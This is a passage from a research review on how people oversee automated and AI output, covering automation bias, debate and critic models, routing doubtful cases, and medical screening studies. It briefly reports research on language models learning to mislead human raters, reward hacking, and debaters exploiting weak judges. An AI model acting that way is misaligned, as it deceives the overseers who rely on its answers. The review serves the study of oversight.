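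Models can also express uncertainty in words. Irons and colleagues cite research by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's trust in an AI system and made them more accurate. Without such cues, people may assume the model is more reliable than it is. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), as cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that people who saw an explanation tended to overestimate language models' accuracy.

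A hedge is most informative if the model uses it only when an answer is doubtful. If every summary ends with "this may contain mistakes", the reader can't tell from the warning which part to check. The "Verify" prompt in Skitka's flight simulator appeared beside every instruction and had no significant effect. But general warnings may sometimes help. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found that a persistent disclaimer tended to improve people's reliance on a language model's answers to logic questions. Other interventions reduced over-reliance but made decisions slower.

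The experiments differed in their tasks, machines and wording, so they do not show when a general warning works. For check results, a specific warning also shows the approver what to do. If the warning reads "Refunds were not tested in this version" rather than "results may be incomplete," the approver does not have to find the gap before someone can close it.

### When refusing takes more work than approving

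An approver who notices a problem still has to act on it. Many approval pages allow approval with one click but require a written explanation or a proposed repair for a refusal. In the cost-benefit model, this extra work reduces what the approver gains by finding a fault.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the study of 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. Participants judged whether an AI system had extracted the correct greenhouse gas emissions figure from each of ten tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while the others also had to enter the right one.

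People who had to enter a correction flagged fewer figures than those who only had to flag errors. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same (68% versus 66%), and a fuller statistical analysis found no significant difference. Some may have avoided the extra work, while others may have started looking for the right figure and found that the suggestion was already correct.

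Whether this change is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is. For a database of emissions figures, a missed error and a needless correction might be about equally harmful. For a software release, missing a serious fault is usually worse than asking someone to take another look. If refusing takes more work than approving, the approver will tend to make the more harmful error more often.

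Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge the answer and another correct it. On the shop's release page, "Approve" and "Send back" could each take one click. A developer would then investigate any release sent back, and the approver could add details later. The team would still need to count how many sound releases approvers sent back, because making refusal easier could also increase unnecessary refusals.

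In this experiment, offering a bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect on how careful people were. The researchers offered half of the participants £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or seemed too hard to win, so a larger reward might work better.

Early errors did not help either. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, but the two groups performed similarly on the remaining seven. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, experiencing an aid's failures during training led people to examine more information. Early errors can reduce trust only if people notice them, and some of Beck and colleagues' participants may not have.

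Participants' attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier for 1,230 of them, predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. More sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Four of the seven suggestions used to measure performance were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, the same sceptics might lose more accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions than they gained by catching errors.

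The type of error mattered much more than whether people had to enter a correction. People caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure depended on a technical distinction between ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. An easier way to refuse would not have helped people who looked at the right evidence but didn't understand it.

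## Judging AI that knows more than the judge

Beck and colleagues found that people can have the right evidence on the screen and not understand it. Researchers in scalable oversight study a more extreme form of this difficulty, looking for ways for people to judge the work of AI systems that may know more than their judges.

Summarizing without false reassurance is especially hard when the AI knows more than the reader, because the reader can't redo the work. The shop's approver can open the payment log and see whether a test passed, but a layperson judging an AI system's answer about contract law can't work out the answer independently to check it. They can only read the AI's argument and search the web. If the summary leaves out the decisive fact, the reader may never learn of it.

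Experimenters still need to know which answers are right. A common solution is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Experimenters choose an AI system that knows more than the participants but less than experts. The experts supply the correct answers, and the participants try to reach them with the system's help.

Human judges have to be more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. If the system is right 75% of the time, that person will also be right 75% of the time without checking anything. Judges do better only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones.

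### Critics and debaters

One early approach was to have a model point out faults. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues showed people summaries together with a model's critiques of them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without them. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to computer code with a model called CriticGPT. It outperformed individual people, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes that people working with it did not outperform the model alone. Critic models can also invent problems, so a reviewer who believes every criticism will reject sound work.

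In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different approach called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate relies on it being harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped both human and AI judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges couldn't see. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was stronger, because they agreed with a stronger adviser more often whether or not it was right.

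Debate probably succeeded partly because the text was hidden from the judges, so the debaters' quotations gave them evidence they lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews later experiments in which the judge could see everything. In these, debate did not consistently help AI judges do better than they did by answering the question directly.

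Poor judging also affects training, because many models learn from people's ratings. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training rewards the convincing one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company that trained its summary-writing model on approvers' satisfaction would run the same risk.

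Researchers have since also used debate to train models. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well without doing the task well. But in another 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

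### Sending people the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the task of deciding whether a sentence written by a chatbot is true, which many people find hard. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority view counted as correct.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that divides a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotes, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 30 of 40 usable runs gave it, the confidence was 75%.

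The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority 71.3%. When the researchers used the workers' majority verdicts for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

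This kind of routing needs a useful confidence score. It also needs people who make different errors from the AI, because people who made the same errors would be just as inaccurate on the cases they receive. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the improvement could be smaller on new sentences.

Routing by confidence also means that people never see the AI's confident errors, so a better display can't help catch them. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept. A team that routes this way should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident cases.

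### Ten versions of the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show the people who receive the doubtful cases. They divided online workers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and eight saw different selections from the AI's search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The instructions and the display warned that the AI's output could be misleading.

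The table gives individual workers' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for four of the groups.

| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (estimate) | 69.8% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

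The estimate follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.

The quotes the AI selected helped people when it was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotes brought no significant improvement (68.7%), so the AI's selection seems to have helped. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more than the quotes when it was right but made people much less accurate when it was wrong.

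A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without any reasoning. This is surprising because the display showed that the AI was unsure, with confidence never above 62% for these sentences. A verdict on its own did not cause statistically significant over-reliance.

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Showing reasoning and verdicts instead of quotes raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when the AI was wrong. If these differences held for other sentences, quotes would give higher overall accuracy only where the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Quotes without a verdict therefore suit the doubtful cases that routing sends to people.

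The evidence for showing only quotes is weaker than it looks in the table. Of the nine kinds of help, only this one significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would still produce a result this extreme about 19% of the time. The quotes also did not significantly outperform most of the other displays. When the researchers offered new groups a bonus for accuracy, people with quotes scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%, not a significant difference. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance on the verdicts either.

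In a larger follow-up, 264 people rated the doubtful sentences with quotes to help them, and their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Combining their verdicts with the AI's on the other sentences was 91.3% accurate overall, compared with 89.3% when people rated the doubtful sentences without help and 87.7% for the AI alone. But the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

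### When raters improve

A later round of the same research supports this explanation. By then the workers had more experience checking facts, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences.

Quotes no longer made a significant difference. When the doubtful sentences were routed to practised people, overall accuracy was 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without. Showing the full output with verdicts and confidence now reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

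Routing therefore remained useful after the quotes stopped helping. Jain and colleagues conclude that teams need to keep adapting the help they give as people's skills change. A display that helps new approvers may hinder them a year later, and a company that tested it only once wouldn't notice. The AI may also improve, changing which cases are worth sending to people.

### Knowing the AI's answer in advance

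In many approvals, people know the machine's conclusion before they begin checking. In two studies, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) tested how this affects people's judgment. They told participants that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with a language model, then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the discussion.

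Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly. The arguments did make people more cautious. On average, those who read them multiplied their odds that the model was right by about 3, compared with about 5 for the others.

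This caution helped when the model was wrong, as people who had read both arguments were then significantly more accurate. The researchers found no matching drop in accuracy when the model was right, but they had not planned this analysis in advance.

Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer despite the model's wrong one. In 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people found contradictions in what the model wrote or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. These methods would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at hiding its errors.

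The second study gave people much more time and let them use outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

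The lists did not help. People who had them scored 73%, and people without them scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the research questions likely to be useful. In the first of two waves, people with the lists did significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

People also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the argument. An approver might likewise confirm that a payment provider had an outage at 02:10 and then feel surer that the shop is safe to release, although the outage may explain only two of the three failed tests. Log links can produce this effect if they support the easy claims but not the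 doubtful conclusion.

Another ten people answered the questions using only web searches and scored 73% on average, about the same as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that working without AI is better, but some people can clearly do well without it.

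These results cast doubt on an earlier, more encouraging experiment. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that some people simply answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

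Such a strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching a model error. It becomes less useful as models learn the facts that people used to contribute. But people may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy also doesn't explain the improvement Bowman and colleagues found in reading comprehension.

### Arguments for both answers

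In Recchia and colleagues' first study, two-sided arguments helped people catch the model's errors better than a conversation with the model alone did. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, which had a different baseline, the arguments were no better than having no AI help at all.

The results largely agree. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, a single full output reduced accuracy from 61.5% to about 45% when the AI was wrong. Showing two opposing outputs prevented most or all of this loss. Two-sided arguments may therefore be a good way to limit the damage from a persuasive summary, but they aren't necessarily better than no persuasive summary.

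The tasks and displays also differed. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people knew little about the questions and could not consult outside sources, so they may have had only the opposing argument to show them that there was a case against the model's answer. Jain and colleagues' participants could search the web. They also had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display. This text came from a model that had not learned to argue for both sides, and participants may have ignored it. They spent about four minutes on each sentence, while Recchia and colleagues' participants spent about seven on each question.

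Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people across five experiments and asked them to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of no more than 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% after. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for whichever statement it was assigned (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

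The final accuracy was still only a little better than guessing. The debate group also began below 50%, so some of them might have improved just by guessing again. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts checked them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar comparison using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Carro and colleagues report that debate improved people's accuracy less in that study than in their own.

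The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because an adviser who is wrong half the time misleads people far more often than a summary of automated checks normally would. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which any oversight method, including debate, had helped human judges do better than an advanced model arguing for the answer it considered right. That comparison is closer to an approver's situation.

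Carro and colleagues found larger improvements when they combined several people's judgments. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. If a release needs several approvers, a company could therefore ask each for an independent judgment before they discuss it.

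AI judges can't simply take over this job. When given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved its accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Both judges already answered most questions correctly before reading the debates, so there were more questions on which the debates could mislead them than help them.

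### One objection that the judge can check

A full debate may be unnecessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a format in which one model proposes an answer and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. The tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles, and no people took part.

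Judges who heard a critic as well as the proposer did better than judges who heard only the proposer in three of five combinations of models. In those three, they scored 7 to 16 points higher on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and they endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

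The critic helped only when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked its objections. In the two combinations where it did not help, judges checked less of the work themselves when they could read a critic's opinion. In one of these, judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. A second opinion can therefore reduce checking, much as an automated aid did for Skitka's students.

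Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested how many layers of criticism are useful to people. They gave 32 university graduates difficult maths questions. Alone, the graduates were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a Qwen model. The large improvement came from reading two of the model's answers to the same question, which raised the graduates' accuracy to 68.8%. Adding two critiques of those answers raised it to 70.3%, and adding critiques of the critiques lowered it to 65.6%. These last two changes amount to one more right answer in 64 and then three fewer, so they could easily be chance.

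For the shop, a second model could examine the release tool's claim that a network problem caused all three payment failures. A useful objection would be "Test 2 failed with a different error, at a time when the provider reported no outage (log 2)." The approver can check this in a minute without understanding the payment system. The second model should also be allowed to report that it found nothing wrong, because requiring an objection to every release would soon produce more false alarms.

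Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before relying on a critic. A software team could plant known faults in past releases and count how many the critic finds that approvers miss on their own. The team could then give approvers a mix of sound and mistaken objections and see whether they open the logs before deciding which to believe.

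## How doctors and patients read a normal result

Patients can't check a medical screening result themselves, for example by examining their own cells under a microscope, so they depend on a short letter that usually contains the word "normal". A radiologist who sees an AI system's "normal" beside an X-ray can check it against the image. Medical researchers have tested how a normal result affects both groups.

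### One extra sentence in the letter

A cervical smear test looks for abnormal cells that could become cancer. It misses some of them, so a woman with a normal result still has a low risk. In 2001, Marteau and colleagues tested how well 1,027 women understood this. When the result said only "normal", 52% understood that some risk remained. When it also included a sentence saying that the risk was low, 70% did. Adding numbers did not improve understanding further.

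French, Maissi and Marteau (2004), in *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results*, surveyed women who had just received real results from a laboratory in Sheffield. Of those with a normal result, 68% correctly said they were unlikely or very unlikely to have cervical cancer, but 23% thought they definitely did not have it. Their letter had said that the smear test "is not infallible", which leaves the reader to work out what this means for her own risk. The sentence in the 2001 experiment stated the risk directly, which may be why it helped, although nobody has compared the two wordings in the same study.

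Okan et al. (2019) list a recommendation against using words such as "low" without numbers, because people interpret the words differently. But people also misread numbers. *How Do Women Interpret the NHS Information Leaflet about Cervical Cancer Screening?* quotes a woman who read that about half of women who have a colposcopy, a closer examination of the cervix, turn out to have abnormal cells that need removing. She applied "half" to everyone screened and was confused to find that only 6 women in 100 had an abnormal result.

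These findings are compatible. The 2001 experiment measured whether women knew that some risk remained, and a word is enough to convey that. An approver weighing the risk against a delay also needs to know its size, and the number should appear in the same sentence as its denominator. Using the earlier figure of 1.2%, a release page could read "Passed. The risk of a serious fault is low: about 1 in 80 releases that pass this check has one." This wording is accurate only if the estimate is sound, and calling the risk "low" would be false reassurance if the check never ran.

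A normal result can also change how people interpret later evidence. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* presents accounts from people who developed bowel cancer after a negative screening test. They had taken the result as "an all clear" or as having "passed", and some recalled the accompanying warning about symptoms only when they thought harder about it. Their later diagnosis may have affected these memories. In the focus groups of *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, some people were surprised that a negative result was no guarantee, but participants generally did not expect it to stop them seeing a doctor if symptoms persisted. People's predictions about themselves may be too optimistic. Similarly, a green line makes it easier for the online shop's approver to dismiss customer support's message about hanging refunds,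 which is the equivalent of a symptom.

### When the test produces no result

Some smears can't be analysed because they contain too few cells or because pus hides the cells. Like an automated check that never ran, these smears produce no result. In 2002–2003 this happened to 9.4% of smears in the UK's screening programme, affecting more than 300,000 women.

The letter in Sheffield told women plainly that there was no result, that this was quite common, that they should arrange a repeat test and that there was "no reason to be worried". French and colleagues found that 71% of the women understood that the test had given no information about whether they had cancer. On average, women without a result were more anxious than women with a normal one, though their anxiety was still within the normal range. They were also more concerned about the result and more likely to think their risk of cancer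 was above average.

Of the 176 women who stayed in the area, 142 had a repeat test within three months. Those who didn't had been more anxious after the first letter, averaging 43.2 on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 36.4 for those who returned. Women who feared the test itself might have been both more anxious and less willing to go back, so the anxiety did not necessarily keep them away. Dissatisfaction with the information was the strongest predictor of anxiety, and French and colleagues concluded that telling women not to worry was not enough.

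An accurate "6 checks did not run" can make the approver uneasy without leading anyone to run the checks. Including who can run the refund check and how long it will take gives the approver something to act on, which adding "this is common" does not.

### A wrong "Normal" beside the X-ray

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested how a wrong all-clear affects readers who can see the evidence themselves. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

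The first session had no AI results. In the other three, "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image and an experimenter read it aloud. The radiologists believed these results came from real AI programs, but the researchers had written them. The results were right for 78 X-rays, wrongly "Abnormal" for eight and wrongly "Normal" for four that showed cancer.

In each session with AI, the researchers told the radiologists either that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or that it would be deleted. In the final session, a box also outlined the suspicious region whenever the AI result was "Abnormal".

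| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was wrongly "Normal" | Needless follow-ups when it was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept on file, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

When they worked alone, the radiologists almost always recognised that these four cancers needed follow-up. When the same images came with a wrong all-clear from the AI, they missed the cancers between a fifth and a third of the time. The session without AI always came first, so the radiologists had more practice with the images when they made these errors. When the AI's results were correct, however, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

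The boxes seem to have helped even on X-rays that had none. When the AI result for a cancer was wrongly "normal", the X-ray never had a box, yet radiologists missed fewer of these cancers in the session with boxes (20.7%, down from 33.0%, p = 0.04). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on the flagged X-rays, leaving more attention for the others. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the images for the fourth time, and this alone might explain the improvement.

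The numbers are also very small. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had guessed that the experiment was about their own behaviour. Five radiologists each read four cancers per session, for a total of 20 readings, so the apparent benefit of the boxes amounts to two or three readings. The rise in misses after a wrong all-clear is much larger, and it appeared in all three AI sessions.

A team could still use the idea with little effort. If a release page links each failure directly to its log line, the approver may have more time to review the checks that passed. Nobody has tested this with software.

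### Keeping a record of disagreement

The comparison between kept and deleted results was better balanced, because some radiologists had the kept session first and others had the deleted session first. When they believed the AI's result would stay on file, they more often ordered needless follow-ups after false alarms (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). They also missed cancers more often after false all-clears (33.0% against 26.7%), but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

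Bernstein and colleagues think that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when the file will record the disagreement, because agreeing looks safer if the patient later sues. No patient or lawyer would see the experiment's files, so it could not reproduce the threat of a lawsuit, and the effect in a hospital could be quite different.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that a doctor may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for disregarding a correct one. According to an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

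Deleting the AI's output would remove some of the pressure to agree with it, but would also destroy the evidence needed to check whether people override the AI when they should. Sánchez instead supports a recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, giving a reason other than the advice itself. This at least treats acceptance and rejection equally, unlike the approval pages that require an explanation only for a refusal.

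It is unknown whether recording reasons improves decisions. The specialists in Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment often justified their choices with the AI agent's arguments, and doctors could do the same.

### When there is no mark to look at

A tool can give an all-clear without stating one. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammograms marked suspicious areas but gave no verdict, so readers had to decide for themselves what an unmarked image meant. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 professional readers to judge 60 cases, including 30 cancers, with such software. They had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software missed. Another 19 readers later judged the same cases without it.

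| What the software did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The difference was statistically significant in the second and third rows but not in the first. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Of the remaining unmarked cancers, readers recalled 33% with the software and 54% without it. The researchers ran the second group only after the first group's results surprised them, so they could not assign readers at random. Differences between the groups may therefore explain part of the gap.

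Relying on the absence of marks had been reasonable until then. The readers with the software had all taken part in an earlier trial of it, in which it left between 6 and 11 normal cases unmarked in each set of 60 cases, but only one or two cancers. In the new set, it left 18 normal cases and nine cancers unmarked, and those nine were two-thirds of the cancers. Some readers do not seem to have noticed. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. A software team could also mistake rarer alarms for an improvement when a check had stopped working.

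A more recent experiment, Taib, Partridge and colleagues' *Automation bias in action*, tested the same ten readers with and without AI while tracking their eyes. The readers came from the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

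Readers also looked slightly less at these cases. They fixated on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation lasted an average of 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues had also proposed this explanation. If it is right, making approvers open a log will not be enough, because they may read an ambiguous line as harmless once they know the check passed.

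False alarms had the opposite effect to that in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment. On normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Similarly, in *Trusting the Tool*, language models challenged a static analyser's false alarms much more often than its false assurances. A mark on a mammogram gives the reader one place to inspect and dismiss. It is unclear why the radiologists reading chest X-rays could not use their boxes in the same way, but they may have seen a follow-up scan as an easy precaution.

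Taib and colleagues advise AI vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that vendors should do this without increasing the number of marks, because cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

### How far experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is, and an apparent AI system suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

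When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three experience levels chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

All the radiologists had the AI's suggestions throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors they would have made alone. Sánchez notes that the system was also wrong far more often than a product in clinical use. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow it when it suggested too high a category, which leads to unnecessary tests rather than missed cancers.

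Other studies also find that seniority helps. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, a higher level of training cut the odds of automation bias by about 91%. The sample is too small for that figure to be reliable, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, with advice from an AI system that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The advice generally improved accuracy when it was correct. But it did not help students on examinations with an abnormality, which are the ones where a miss is possible.

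People may defer to authority in general, not just to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Replacing "AI review: no issues" with "Senior engineer review: no issues" may therefore leave the approver just as likely to be misled when the review is wrong.

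### Training, explanations and doubts that change nothing

Doctors who had been taught about AI were still susceptible to its errors. The randomized trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

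Physicians who received only unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some with inserted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases without inserted errors, so the harm in the other three was probably greater. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

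Explanations have not solved the problem in medicine either. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. A standard AI model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above the clinicians' baseline. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and that explanations did not reduce this harm.

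After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each AI output, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. This is reasonable to test, but in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, a verdict with a low confidence score still led people to over-rely on it.

People sometimes accept advice that they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) presented 21 short cases, each with an AI recommendation, to 59 nurses and nine physicians. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The true share may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted missing answers as rejections. Most participants were nurses, who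 may have had little practice in making such diagnoses.

An approver with a vague doubt may find "refuse" too strong. A third button for asking a colleague to look at one item would let the approver act on that doubt, though Choudhury and colleagues did not test one.

### Good advice that doctors ignore, and trials where AI helped

The same participants rejected 16% of the correct recommendations, which is under-reliance. Specialists may do this too. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have written poor prompts. The trial measured neither,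 so it does not show why access to the model failed to improve their results.

The most realistic evidence is more favourable to AI. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two people, as is standard. With AI, readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their workload fell by 44%. If false all-clears had hidden many cancers, more cancers would have caused symptoms before the next screening. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. In two randomized colonoscopy trials, software that marks possible growths raised the share of patients found to have a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other.

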